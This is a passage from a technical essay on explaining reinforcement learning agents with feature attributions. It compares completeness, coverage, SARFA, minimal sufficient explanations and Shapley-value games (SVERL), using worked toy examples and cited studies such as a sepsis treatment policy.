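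Completeness implies output coverage whenever an action's Q-value differs from its baseline in at least one of the states examined. In that state, the shares in the action's column must add up to Q − Q₀, which isn't zero, so they can't all be zero. With n features, at least one share must be as large in magnitude as |Q − Q₀| / n, because n smaller shares couldn't add up to the total.

The baseline condition is mild. In *Evaluation of SHAP for RL* (2024), the agent's action equals its average action plus the SHAP values of everything it observes. With this kind of baseline, an output with an empty column would always equal its average, so any output that varies over the averaged states has a nonempty column.

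Completeness doesn't imply input coverage, even for features the agent uses. An explainer could give velocity the whole difference between each Q-value and its baseline. When all the small agent's features equal 1, the shares of position, velocity and colour would be (0, 3, 0) for left and (0, 4, 0) for right. The sums are correct in every state, but position's row is always all zeros, even though position accounts for most of Q(left).

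Adding the null-feature axiom doesn't solve the problem. An explainer could still assign the whole difference to the first feature in the list that affects the output. Unused features would get zero, as the axiom requires, but position would get all the credit for Q(left) and velocity would get none, even though Q(left) depends on both. Velocity's row would have a nonzero entry only because Q(right) also depends on velocity.

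Shapley values do better. If absent features take reference values, every feature the agent uses has a nonzero Shapley value in at least one state. The proof uses Harsanyi dividends, the parts of a Q-value that each disappear when any feature in their group is absent:

1. If the agent uses velocity, some part that isn't always zero belongs to a group containing velocity. Choose the smallest such group.
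2. Find a state in which this part is nonzero, and set every feature outside the group to its reference value.
3. No other part involving velocity contributes in this state. Velocity's Shapley value is therefore the chosen part divided by the number of features in the group, which isn't zero.

This is how velocity gets its 0.5 in Q(left), where the smallest group is position and velocity together.

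Integrated gradients has the same property if the Q-value is a smooth function of the features. Velocity's share can be zero in every state only if the slope with respect to velocity averages zero over every stretch of every line that starts at the reference input. This requires the slope to be zero all along those lines, so the agent doesn't use velocity.

Even if both arguments hold, the agent may never visit those states, so a feature it uses can still have an empty row in a sample of real episodes.

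### Features the agent doesn't use

Requiring explanations to have input coverage contradicts the null-feature axiom when the agent ignores a feature. The small agent ignores colour, so the axiom requires colour's row to be zero in every state, but input coverage requires a nonzero entry somewhere in that row.

Completeness sharpens the conflict. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if an output depends on only one feature, any complete attribution that satisfies the null-feature axiom must give that feature the whole difference from the baseline. An explainer that gave colour 0.5 of Q(right) would therefore have to reduce velocity's attribution by 0.5 or let the column add up to 4.5 instead of 4.

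Explanations should not have to credit input features that the model ignores. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) observes that attribution methods define attribution differently, but that any of them would produce an undeniably bad explanation if it highlighted features the model completely ignores. One of its examples is a cancer detector that receives X-ray images with timestamps. The model might exploit the timestamp, or rely only on medical features, as a doctor would. If every explanation had to give the timestamp some credit, nobody could use explanations to find out which of these the model does.

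Input coverage avoids this defect if it instead says that **an explanation should cover a feature exactly when the model uses it**. A feature the model uses should have a nonzero share in at least one state, and a feature it doesn't use should have a share of zero in every state. The null-feature axiom already includes the requirement for unused features, so only the requirement for used features is new.

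The corresponding rule for outputs, that a column should be empty exactly when the output is constant, follows from completeness and the null-feature axiom. If an output is constant, no feature affects it, so all its shares must be zero. If it varies, it differs from its baseline somewhere, so by the proof above it must have a nonzero share there.

The X-ray example comes from a study that also proposes a score for explanations when the features the model uses are known. The score is the sum of the absolute attributions of those features divided by the sum for all features, and it should be close to 100%. For the small agent's Q(left), the correct shares (2.5, 0.5, 0) score 100%. Moving 0.5 from position to colour lowers the score to 83%, and the equal-split explainer gets 67%. But an explainer that gives all 3 to position and none to velocity also scores 100%, because the score only detects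 credit given to unused features.

### Removing and shuffling features

To find out which features a trained network uses, one has to interfere with them and observe what happens. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for an agent that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool COOL-MC combines reinforcement learning with model checking, which calculates the exact probability of an event in a mathematical model instead of estimating it from samples.

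The environment is a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. It has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory values. Each of the 25 actions pairs one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The trained policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this environment. The worst possible policy would achieve 0.633.

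Gross uses two methods to measure how much the policy relies on each feature. Feature pruning zeroes all the weights that connect a feature to the network's first layer, so the feature can no longer affect the output. COOL-MC then works out which states the altered policy reaches and recalculates the survival probability. Permutation leaves the network unchanged but shuffles one feature's values among the observations, keeping the other features fixed. It records how the choice of action changes, so the features can be ranked separately in each state.

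Both methods identify the total dose of intravenous fluid in the previous four hours as the most important feature. Pruning it causes the largest fall in survival, and permutation ranks it first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may be continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail where the two are no longer correlated. The policy's survival probability was already optimal, so it did not reveal this problem.

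There is strong evidence that the policy uses the previous dose, but weaker evidence that it neglects the patient's condition, because a ranking doesn't show how far behind the other features are. In the remaining 6.6% of states another feature ranks first, so the policy presumably uses at least one more. Another possible reason the previous dose dominates is that the network only ever sees 716 different lists of values, so a precise enough dose could identify the state and let the network recall the right treatment. Such a policy would also generalise badly, but because of memorisation.

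Pruning can also miss features that the policy uses. A fall in survival proves that the policy uses the removed feature, but a feature could decide between two equally good treatments without affecting survival. Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that share information, as with the camera and the radar. The 47 features include a score for organ failure and several of the measurements that such scores summarise. Removing the score might change little because the network can get much the same information from the measurements, and vice versa.

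Neither method gives a separate result for each action. The policy chooses the maximum dose of both treatments in only 2.8% of states, or about 20. If one feature determined that choice and no other, a ranking over all the states would hardly reflect it.

### Counting features action by action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) do look at individual actions. They record what a trained agent does in each state and search for the shortest set of logical rules that fits the record. One of their test environments is a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves. A typical rule is that a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

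They compute two measures from these rules. The activation rate of an action is the fraction of the times the agent took it in which the rules also prescribe it. Feature coverage is the share of all conditions in the rules that involve a given feature:

feature coverage = number of conditions that mention the feature / number of conditions in all the rules

The published formula applies to the whole rule set. The results also include figures for single actions, presumably calculated with the same ratio but using only the rules for each action.

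Veronese and colleagues print the ten rules that describe one of the warehouse robots at the end of training. Counting the conditions that name a feature, and leaving aside the numerical limits on distance, gives this table:

| Feature | Forward | Left | Right | Load | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot is carrying | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 (42%) |
| Shelf due for delivery | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 (33%) |
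| Delivery point | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (12.5%) |
| Other robot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 (12.5%) |

Four cells contain a zero, but every row and column has at least one nonzero cell, so the rules meet both coverage conditions. Separating the actions is useful because it shows that the other robot has no influence on turning right. The only rule for that action is to turn right when carrying a shelf due for delivery with the delivery point to the east.

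On average, coverage of the shelves due for delivery rose during training, while coverage of the delivery point fell slightly, from 25% to 20%. The shelves were much more prominent for loading than in the policy as a whole. In the ten rules above, however, they account for a third of the conditions both for loading and overall, so a single rule set can be unrepresentative. In a driving environment, the distance to other vehicles and the presence of crossing vehicles dominated. Whether another vehicle was directly in front or in the same lane hardly appeared in the rules.

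These figures describe the rules, which are only a rough approximation of the agent. In the warehouse, the full rule set's activation rate rose from around 8% at the start of training to almost 30% at the end. The rules therefore still didn't cover most of the robots' behaviour, and a feature that never appears in them could be important to the network. The search for the shortest rules makes this more likely, because it drops any feature whose information another one already supplies.

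The choice of concepts also limits what the rules can cover. In the driving environment, the network observes the position, velocity and heading of up to fifteen vehicles, but the concepts available to the rules use only positions. Velocity can't appear in any rule, so the metric can't show whether the agent uses it.

Veronese and colleagues also run a permutation test. They randomly change the values in the rules' conditions, for example from carrying one kind of shelf to carrying another, and recompute the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most for conditions about what the robot is carrying and about shelves due for delivery. It fell least for conditions about the other robot, and they suggest removing that concept from the list. The test shows which concepts the rules depend on, but Gross's permutation is better evidence of what an agent uses because it changes the network's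 own inputs.

The activation rate can reveal an unexplained action. In a game where an adversary tries to reach a landmark that two other agents protect, the adversary's activation rates for moving up and moving down fell to zero during training. The researchers attributed this to the states it encountered, in which the landmarks were often almost side by side, so it rarely moved vertically. By the end of training, the rules explained none of its vertical moves, although the network still had outputs for both directions.

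### Checking the environment first

Some features are useless to any agent in a given environment, and one can look for them before training begins. In *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Xu and Chen (2021) propose that at least one state feature should help predict the reward, and that at least one such feature should respond to the agent's actions. Observing the state is pointless if no feature predicts the reward, and the agent can't steer towards better states if the predictive features never respond to its actions.

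The tool collects data from random actions and trains ten networks to predict the next state and the reward. It measures a feature's contribution to the reward by replacing its values with their average and recording how much the prediction error rises. To measure the feature's sensitivity to actions, it shuffles the actions and records how much the prediction of the feature's next value changes. Some change occurs even when actions have no effect, so the tool subtracts the change found in networks trained on shuffled actions. A network may rely on only one of several correlated features, so Xu and Chen randomly hide input features during training.

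They tested the tool on seven artificial environments with ten features and two actions each, and the results matched their expectations in all seven. In one of them, an action makes the features count upwards, and the reward arrives only when one particular feature exceeds 4. This environment passes the check, which requires at least one useful feature, and an agent could do well in it by using that feature alone. Input coverage requires every feature to matter, so such an agent would fail it on the other nine, even though nothing is wrong with the agent or the environment.

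Another of the seven environments passes although no agent could learn anything useful in it. A hidden factor, fixed at the start of each episode, influences both the features and the reward, while the actions influence only the features. Every feature then predicts the reward and responds to actions, but no action can raise the reward. Xu and Chen designed this case deliberately and list hidden causes among the tool's limitations. They therefore call a passing environment only "potentially" suitable for reinforcement learning.

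## The case for explanations that select instead of covering everything

A chess position can contain up to 32 pieces, and most of them have little to do with any particular move. A complete attribution still has to account for every piece that affects the predicted value. The case for selective explanations is that someone who asks why an agent made a move wants to know which pieces decided it, and listing the others makes those harder to see.

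*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a white bishop that moves to b6, where it traps black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap. But removing it makes white's position much worse whatever move white plays, so an explainer that measures the change in predicted value wrongly marks the queen as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes another bishop move more attractive without affecting the move to b6, so an explainer that measures any change in the policy wrongly marks the pawn as important.

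### How SARFA scores a feature

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), explains only the action the agent chose. It removes one feature at a time and scores it in four steps:

1. Convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q, both before and after the removal. Ignore actions that are legal in only one of the two states.
2. Measure specificity as Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability. For white's queen Δp is near zero, because all the Q-values fall together.
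3. Measure relevance. Set the chosen action aside, apply softmax to the others, and compute how far the removal changes their probabilities. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if nothing changes. Then K = 1 / (1 + D), so K is 1 if the other actions keep their proportions and approaches 0 as they change more.
4. Combine the two with a harmonic mean, 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is low if either number is low.

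Setting aside one of only two actions leaves nothing to compare, so we give the small agent the third action from before, quit, with a Q-value of 0. The agent goes right when every feature is 1.

| Feature set to 0 | Q(left), Q(right), Q(quit) | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 2, 0, 0 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Position | 0, 4, 0 | −0.24 | 0.54 | none |
| Colour | 3, 4, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

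Removing position makes the agent more likely to go right, because position was a reason to go left. Puri and colleagues define SARFA scores between 0 and 1, so the scores can't represent evidence against the chosen action.

The scores add up to 0.75, while Q(right) is 4 and its lead over Q(left) is 1. The sum doesn't have to match either number, because SARFA's four steps work with changes in probability and never divide up a total. Specificity can contradict completeness. If a full fuel tank added 5 to all three Q-values, a complete attribution with an empty tank as the baseline would have to give fuel a score of 5 for each Q-value. SARFA would give it 0, since fuel doesn't favour any action.

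The formula can score two features differently even when the chosen action depends on them equally. A removal that lowers the chosen action's probability by 0.6 scores 0.75 if the other actions keep their proportions, but only 0.3 if D is 4. The scores also depend on the units of reward. Dividing every Q-value by 100 would not change how the small agent acts, but it would lower velocity's score from 0.75 to about 0.015.

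### Chess players as judges

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 40 chess players rated 1600 to 2000, who each saw 15 puzzles. Each puzzle came with no saliency map, a map from SARFA, or a map from one of two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead and evaluates positions with heuristics.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
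|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The maps from the two earlier methods apparently did more harm than good. Puri and colleagues write that the Iyer maps were slightly better than no map, but their own figures contradict this, so I wouldn't rely on that comparison.

They also asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and took a majority vote. SARFA matched the experts' choices better than the earlier methods did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 (random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1). This score stayed the same when they removed a random piece that either the experts or SARFA had considered unimportant. The harmonic mean of specificity and relevance also did better than either measure alone or other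 ways of combining them.

Both experiments test whether the maps help people or match their judgments. A puzzle has one correct move, so a map that highlights the pieces behind that move is a good hint. This is useful for teaching chess but only indirect evidence about what the program computes. If an agent found the right move for a strange reason, a faithful map would score lower for showing that reason. SARFA also only removes pieces, so it can't highlight an empty square, even though that square may be what makes a move possible.

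### Objects out of reach

Explanations can also select features by distance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that food and ghosts many steps away from Pac-Man can receive very high attributions. They propose that an explanation of the next action should depend more on features the agent can soon interact with. They measure this "reachability" using knowledge of the game. In Pac-Man, it is the number of squares between the agent and the object, and in Breakout, it depends on how many bricks are in the way.

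To check this choice, they altered all the features at a given distance and recorded whether the agent's preferred action changed. Across 6,000 Pac-Man states, altering distant features rarely changed the preferred action.

The next test was to predict the agent's action from its attributions. Each feature within a certain distance was counted as a vote for the action it contributed to most. The predictions were usually best at an intermediate distance, so the best explanation of the agent's behaviour usually included more than the nearest objects but less than the whole screen. In Space Invaders, the best limit was only 1% of the maximum distance.

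This is good evidence that a short-range explanation can suffice for the next move. It doesn't prove that the high attributions to distant objects were wrong, because a feature can change a Q-value without changing which action has the highest one. For example, distant food may add to the return whichever way Pac-Man turns first. Chen and colleagues also suspect that some of the methods are faulty, because integrated gradients and similar explainers query the network on states that may never occur in the game.

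### The fewest reasons that justify an action

SARFA ranks features but doesn't determine how many to show. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, had already proposed a precise rule for that. Their setting is a decision problem with known rules, whose states consist of several variables. The value of the best policy is a sum of terms, one for each situation that brings a reward:

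term = expected number of visits to the situation × reward there

An explanation is sufficient if its terms prove that the recommended action is optimal, and minimal if no smaller number of terms would prove it. The proof has to hold in the worst case, so each omitted term is counted as if its situation gave the lowest possible reward. For example, the terms might be 6, 3 and 1, and the lowest possible reward 0. The first term is then enough if the next-best action is worth 5, but the explanation needs the first two if that action is worth 8.

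Unlike SARFA's scores, these explanations don't depend on the units of reward. Khan and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves the explanation unchanged.

The explanations were short in both test problems. For recommending university courses, the explanation needed only one of four possible terms in 134 of 182 states, and two in the other 48. For prompting people with dementia while they wash their hands, there were 19 possible terms, and none of 382 random starting states needed more than six. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was almost as good as the best.

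Khan and colleagues also showed course recommendations to 37 students. In 59% of cases, the students could understand the computed explanation without further information, and in 76% they believed it was accurate. They initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in 9 of those cases. However, in 69% of cases they wanted more information, often about interests or career plans, which no selection of terms could have supplied because the model didn't include them.

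Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning agents whose reward is the sum of several types of reward. They compare two actions by the difference in predicted return for each type. If the preferred action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 4 and 2, the advantages of 5 and 3 are enough to outweigh both disadvantages.

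A matching set of disadvantages shows why a shorter list of advantages wouldn't be enough. The formula in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) leaves out the smallest selected advantage and finds the fewest disadvantages whose total exceeds what remains. In this example 5 remains, so the explanation must include both disadvantages. This corrects one of SARFA's omissions by also showing the reader what counted against the choice.

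*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies minimal sufficiency to what the agent observes. For each type of reward, a network learns a mask that selects part of the state. The selected part should contain all the information needed to predict that reward and as little else as possible. The parts selected for different rewards should also overlap little.

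In Gopher, the masks kept roughly a tenth of the state, and 84.6% of the time the agent chose the same action from that part as from the full state. In MsPacman, the masks kept about 44% of the state, but the actions matched only 65.8% of the time. Without the penalties that keep masks small and separate, the actions matched 88.2% of the time, but the masks kept 93% of the state. So the smaller masks in MsPacman left out information that affected about a third of the agent's decisions. The masks only had to keep enough of the state to predict rewards, and that isn't always enough to predict the agent's actions.

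### Completeness and soundness in the logical sense

The selected features may not have caused the agent's choice, even if they are enough to reproduce it. If we keep only the small agent's velocity and set the other features to 0, the agent still goes right, so velocity seems to explain the choice. But if we keep only position, the agent goes left, and by the same reasoning position would explain an action the agent didn't take.

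Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, use two terms from logic to describe this problem in image classifiers. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove a false one. Here, the statement is that the network assigns a certain label to an image, and the saliency map is the proof. To test the proof, they keep only the highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey and average the network's probability for the label over different numbers of kept pixels. If f is the network's probability for the full image and g is this average, then:

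- Completeness requires g ≥ αf, so a label that is probable for the full image stays probable.
- Soundness requires g ≤ f/β, so an improbable label doesn't become probable.

Both α and β are at most 1, and higher is better. The explainer has to produce a map for every label, including labels the network rejects.

For one photograph, the network assigned a probability of 0.67 to "desk" and 0.13 to "desktop computer". A method that favoured smooth maps gave average probabilities of 0.65 and 0.15, close to the originals. With less smoothing, the averages were 0.70 and 0.29, which improves completeness but more than doubles the apparent support for a label to which the network had assigned a low probability. In a more extreme case, the network assigned a probability of at least 99% to "bird", yet a suitable mask raised the average probability of "frog" to 0.71.

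Gupta and colleagues note that some earlier work on saliency uses "completeness" in a somewhat different sense, close to the additive one used so far, in which the scores must add up exactly to the network's output for the label before that output is converted to a probability. Logical completeness concerns what the network does when it receives only the top-ranked features, and together with soundness it is meant to keep g close to f. The equal-split explainer's scores always have the correct sum, but it ranks all features equally and so can't identify the ones that preserve the output. The explanation "velocity" preserves the small agent's choice, although it has no scores to add up.

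Soundness is the more valuable addition for selective explanations, because it is easy to preserve the output by searching for a subset that makes the explanation look good. Khan and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by assuming the worst about omitted terms instead of hiding them from the model, so it can't justify an action that isn't optimal.

### What a selection can hide

The main objection to selection is that it can remove a feature designers need to know about. When Lu and colleagues made ordinary saliency maps of an agent playing Gopher, the map for one Q-value highlighted the scoreboard. They call this a causal fallacy, because the score changes as a result of the reward. Their own method treats the scoreboard as irrelevant from the start and trains the network's representation to ignore it.

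But a network can use the scoreboard whether or not it makes sense to do so. Lu and colleagues themselves suggest that training may have led an agent to link its behaviour to the displayed score. If so, a map that highlights the scoreboard reveals a fault that a map without it would hide. Gupta and colleagues note that in images, too, something that looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network. Limiting explanations to reachable objects carries a similar risk, since a distance limit would exclude a distant object even in the rare states where it changes the action.

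Minor features can be left out even if nobody chooses what to exclude. Suppose an agent's shares are 3.5 for velocity, 1 for position and 0.5 for the scoreboard in every state. An explanation that shows the top two features would never mention the scoreboard, although it accounts for a tenth of the total. Ties can also exclude a feature that is just as important as those shown. If there are three advantages of 2 each and one disadvantage of 3, any two advantages are sufficient to outweigh the disadvantage, so the explanation omits the third.

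### Showing part of a complete attribution

These omissions matter less if the complete attribution is still available. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, compute a complete attribution and then select from it. Their agent predicts meaningful properties of the future, such as how much fuel it will use, and calculates its Q-values from those predictions. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they apply integrated gradients with the predictions for the less preferred action as the baseline. Each prediction's share can be positive or negative, and the shares add up to the difference between the two Q-values. They then highlight the smallest set of positive shares that together outweigh all the negative ones.

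When the small agent prefers right to left, velocity's share of +3.5 outweighs position's −2.5 on its own, so the short explanation is "velocity".

Short, selective explanations can expose an agent's faults. In Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, one agent correctly pushed left when the cart was near the right edge. In the mirror image of that state, it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge. The explanation highlighted the pole's angle as the reason, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned that the left edge was dangerous.

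In a strategy game called Tug of War, the agent could afford to defend a base under heavy attack but bought only one building there, and lost. The short explanation attributed this choice to the damage the agent expected to inflict elsewhere. The full attribution also showed that the agent recognised the defensive value of the other action but gave it too little weight. Lin and colleagues traced this to training against an opponent that had never won with such an attack.

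So an explanation can be both complete and brief if designers compute all the shares, show a few, and report the sum of the rest on one line. Brief explanations can also satisfy input coverage, which only requires each feature to appear in the explanation of some state, so a thousand one-line explanations may together mention every feature. Designers should check coverage on the full tables before shortening them, as the scoreboard with a constant share of 0.5 shows. Khan and colleagues similarly say that sufficiency helps designers debug a model and minimality helps users understand it.

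SARFA is harder to reconcile with completeness, because it doesn't produce a full attribution from which a reader could recover what its map omits. SARFA and the complete methods disagree partly because they explain different quantities. If fuel adds 5 to every Q-value, it should receive 5 in an attribution of any one Q-value but 0 in an attribution of the difference between two, and SARFA agrees with the complete methods about the difference. They still disagree about a feature that supports the chosen action but also changes the relative values of the other actions. SARFA lowers the feature's score for changing those values, whereas a complete attribution of the chosen action's lead over one alternative ignores the remaining actions.

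## Which quantity should add up: the prediction, the action or the result

Someone has to choose the total that attributions add up to, and for most of those discussed so far it was a Q-value. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argue that this choice misleads anyone who wants to know which features help an agent perform well. A value function predicts the return from a state or, for Q-values, from an action in a state, so its attributions explain that prediction.

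They argue that applying Shapley values to the value function's prediction leaves out any change in behaviour caused by a missing feature. A Shapley value compares an output with and without knowledge of the feature. An agent that couldn't see the feature might act differently and collect a different return, but the value function still predicts the return of the original agent, which sees everything.

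The first example is a grid of four squares in two rows. Each move subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, reaching the goal above the top row adds 10, and going north is the best action everywhere. The Q-value of going north is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the top row. Someone who knows neither of the agent's coordinates would predict the average, 8.5. If the agent is in the bottom row, learning the vertical coordinate lowers the prediction to 8, and learning the horizontal coordinate doesn't change it. The attributions are therefore −0.5 and 0, which add up to 8 − 8.5, as completeness requires. Yet the agent would go north and receive a total reward of 8 even if it could see neither coordinate, so neither affects its performance.

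Conversely, a feature can matter to the agent's choice of action and get no attribution. When two perfect players play Tic-Tac-Toe, every game is a draw, so every position has a value of 0 and every attribution is 0. This includes positions where the opponent will win on the next move unless the agent blocks, even though the two squares the opponent has marked determine where the agent must play. The zeros still pass the completeness check, since they add up to the difference in value, 0 − 0. The problem is less serious for attributions of Q-values. Blocking has a Q-value of 0 and every other move has −1, so an explainer that divided up this difference could assign some of it to the two squares.

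### Three games

Beechey and colleagues later extended their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), so that behaviour, outcomes and predictions each have a cooperative game of their own. The games differ in what v(S) measures:

| Game | v(S) | What the shares add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability that the agent takes a given action if it knows only the features in S | The action's probability minus its average over the states the agent visits |
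| Outcomes | Return the agent collects if it knows only the features in S in this state and everything in all others | The agent's return minus its return if it knew nothing in this state |
| Predictions | Return that a forecaster expects from the features in S alone | The forecast minus the average forecast over the states the agent visits |

Each set of shares satisfies the four Shapley axioms, including completeness, so a user can't choose between the games by checking the axioms. When the action is a quantity such as a torque, the behaviour game divides up the average action instead of a probability.

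SVERL usually removes features by averaging the agent's behavior over the visited states that match the current one on the remaining features. In the outcome game, the agent acts without the removed features only in the state being explained, so any change in the return comes from their absence there. The 2023 paper also has a global version, in which the agent acts without them in every state.

### The road sign

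The vehicle that follows road signs shows how much the three games can differ. Its first sign points right and reads 10 miles. The vehicle turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and reads 2 miles. It turns left and arrives. Each action has a reward of −1, arriving adds 10 and there is no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The road to the left of the first junction is equally long, but turning right at the second would take the vehicle off the map and end the episode with a return of −1.

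The attributions depend on what the vehicle would do if it could read only part of a sign. Beechey and colleagues compare two agents that behave identically when they can read the whole sign. Agent A follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can also use the distance, turning right when it sees 10 miles and left when it sees 2 miles.

At the first junction, Agent A turns right with probability 1 if it sees the direction and 0.5 if it doesn't, whether or not it sees the distance. Direction therefore gets 0.5 and distance gets 0. For Agent B, whichever feature is added first raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. At the second junction, a random turn has an expected return of 4, halfway between 9 and −1. This leaves 5 units of return to divide between the features. Direction gets all 5 for Agent A, and each feature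 gets 2.5 for Agent B.

| What the shares explain | Agent A: direction, distance | Agent B: direction, distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, probability of turning right | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First junction, return | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First junction, predicted return | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Second junction, probability of turning left | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |
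| Second junction, return | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 |
| Second junction, predicted return | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |

The prediction rows are the same for both agents because they describe a forecaster who knows the vehicle's route. The average forecast is 8.5, and either feature alone reveals which junction the vehicle has reached. Distance lowers the forecast at the first junction because the goal is still far away. Direction gets the same share because signs on this route happen to point right only at the start, even though pointing right doesn't make a journey longer.

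Each feature's two prediction shares, −0.25 and +0.25, average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's share in a prediction or an action probability always averages to zero over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Anyone who tested input coverage on these averages would conclude that the agent uses no features, so the test needs absolute values. Outcome shares needn't average to zero, because their baseline isn't an average over the visited states.

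A feature can have a positive share in one quantity and a negative share in another. In a two-letter version of Mastermind, the agent has three guesses at a code made of As and Bs, and each wrong guess costs 1. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This clue has a large positive share in the agent's next action and in its return, because the agent uses it to choose what to try. It has a large negative share in the prediction, because two codes remain possible, while a clue of 0 would have left only BB.

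### What a choice is worth

The outcome rows in the road-sign table follow from the behaviour rows. If there are two actions and the vehicle never revisits a junction, a feature's share in the return equals its share in the probability of an action multiplied by how much higher the return is for that action than for the other. At the second junction, turning left gives a return 10 higher than turning right, so a share of 0.25 in the probability of turning left becomes a share of 2.5 in the return. At the first junction, both turns give the same return, so every feature's share in the return is zero.

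With more than two actions, one gets a feature's contribution to the return by multiplying its contribution to each action's probability by that action's return and adding up the products. In one state of another gridworld, the horizontal coordinate contributes more than the vertical one to the probability of the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return because the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst action more likely.

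Missing information reduces the agent's total reward more where the agent can repeat a mistake. In one square of a third grid, the best move is east, and going north gives a reward of -1 and leaves the agent where it was. If the agent knows neither coordinate, it goes east one time in seven and collects 0 on average. If it knows only the vertical coordinate, it goes east one time in three and collects 4 on average. If it knows the horizontal coordinate, it always goes east and collects 6. The shares are therefore 4 for the horizontal coordinate and 2 for the vertical one.

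People can easily find convincing explanations for incorrect attributions. In a simulated taxi task, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* accidentally swapped the contributions of the two coordinates and gave a plausible reason why the vertical one mattered more. Beechey and colleagues corrected this in the later paper. A completeness check couldn't have revealed the mistake, because swapping two contributions doesn't change their sum.

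Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out in *BXRL* that SVERL's outcome attributions can give zero to a feature that strongly affects how the environment works, if the agent doesn't need it to make good decisions. In the four-square grid, for example, the vertical coordinate gets zero even though it determines how far away the goal is. This is because the outcome game measures how much knowing a feature helps the agent. Similarly, a driver can go further on a full tank than an empty one, but reading the fuel gauge doesn't help if the driver would take the same road whatever it shows.

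Rachum and colleagues propose letting the user choose the total that attributions add up to, by replacing the return with a behaviour measure. This can be any function that turns a policy into a number, such as the average probability that a car doesn't slow down when the vehicle ahead is close. Some faults are visible only in such an average. If a music service answers 10% of requests with the same song, the pattern needs explaining even though no single choice of that song does. They haven't implemented the adapted version of SVERL, so nobody knows yet how informative its attributions would be.

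### Value and choice in the small agent

The same questions apply to the small agent in the state where every feature is 1. We treat absent features as 0 and assume the agent picks left or right with equal probability when their Q-values are equal. We also assume that going left earns 3, as the agent predicts, but going right earns only 1, which is less than it predicts.

| What the shares explain | Position | Velocity | Colour | Sum |
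|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(right) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q(right) − Q(left) | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of going right | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Actual return | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Every row is complete. The last row adds up to −1 because the agent earns 1, while choosing by coin toss would have earned 2 on average. Velocity raises the forecast and makes the agent go right, but it lowers the return because the agent would have done better going left.

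The second row suits the common question of why the agent did one thing instead of another. Lin and colleagues divided up this kind of difference between Q-values. For the same question, Rachum and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two actions' probabilities.

Adding 5 × colour to both Q-values gives colour an attribution of 5 for each Q-value and 0 for their difference, like the fuel tank that added 5 to every Q-value. Colour now has the largest share in both Q-values, although it cannot change the agent's action in any state.

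The altered agent also passes input coverage, which the original failed, even though the two agents act identically in every state. A coverage result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which output the attributions explain. Designers who worry that an agent ignores red lights should run the check on its action probabilities or on differences between its Q-values.

The difference between two actions' Q-values can change without changing which action the agent chooses. If velocity rises from 1 to 2, the Q-value of going right minus that of going left grows from 1 to 4, but the agent goes right in both cases.

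### Shaped rewards

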